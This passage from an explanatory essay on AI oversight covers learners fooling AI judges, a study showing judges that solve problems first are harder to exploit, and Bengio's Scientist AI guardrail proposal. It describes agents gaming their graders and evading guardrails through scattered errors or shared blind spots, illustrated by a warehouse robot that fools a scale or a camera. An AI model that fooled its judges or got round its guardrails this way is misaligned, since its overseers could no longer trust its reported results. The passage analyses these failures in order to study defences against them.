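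Such a judge could avoid many of the scale's mistakes because it could distinguish a box from a robot's arm. Some evidence suggests that better judges are harder to exploit. Across the 12 judge-learner pairings in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), learners fooled the more discerning judges less thoroughly. The rank correlation was −0.69, though with so few pairings the plausible range ran from −0.94 to −0.14.

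How a capable judge forms its opinion may matter as much as how much it knows. Zhou asked a judge to rework each problem while looking at the learner's answer, and it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the learner's, it accepted 1.2 per cent. The model was the same, so the improvement didn't come from different training data. The improvement depended on the judge being able to solve about 93 per cent of the problems by itself, and on each problem having one correct answer to compare. The warehouse judge could do something similar by counting the boxes on the shelf before it reads the robot's report.

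In June 2026, a team led by Bengio published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical safety argument for Scientist AI. The system's training reward would never depend on the effects of its predictions, so it would have no incentive to make them come true. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The team proves that training is unlikely to produce such a system if such coordinated patterns are rare to begin with and training behaves as the team assumes.

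The proof addresses dangers that arise within the predictor, not whether its mistakes coincide with an agent's. An agent trained to get past the guardrail might not need coordinated errors, because a few scattered ones could be enough if it could find them. Shared data could make this easier, since a predictor and an agent that learn from many of the same texts and images may have the same blind spots, even if their purposes differ. The correlations between leading models make this a serious concern, but those models were all built in broadly similar ways, so they may not be a good guide to a system trained as Bengio proposes.

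Cost is another objection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) points out that the proposal itself requires a guardrail to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If the trusted system is equally capable and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one. One possible answer is that the agent has skills the predictor lacks, such as controlling an arm. But a warehouse would then pay for two advanced systems where a scale might be enough, at least until the robot learned to change the reading by leaning on it.

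Scientist AI is still at an early stage. Its nonprofit developer, LawZero, received a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). LawZero presented the safety argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later in July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026).

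Even a finished Scientist AI might need evidence from outside the robot's camera feed, such as the scale's reading, to notice a convincing photograph stuck to the lens.
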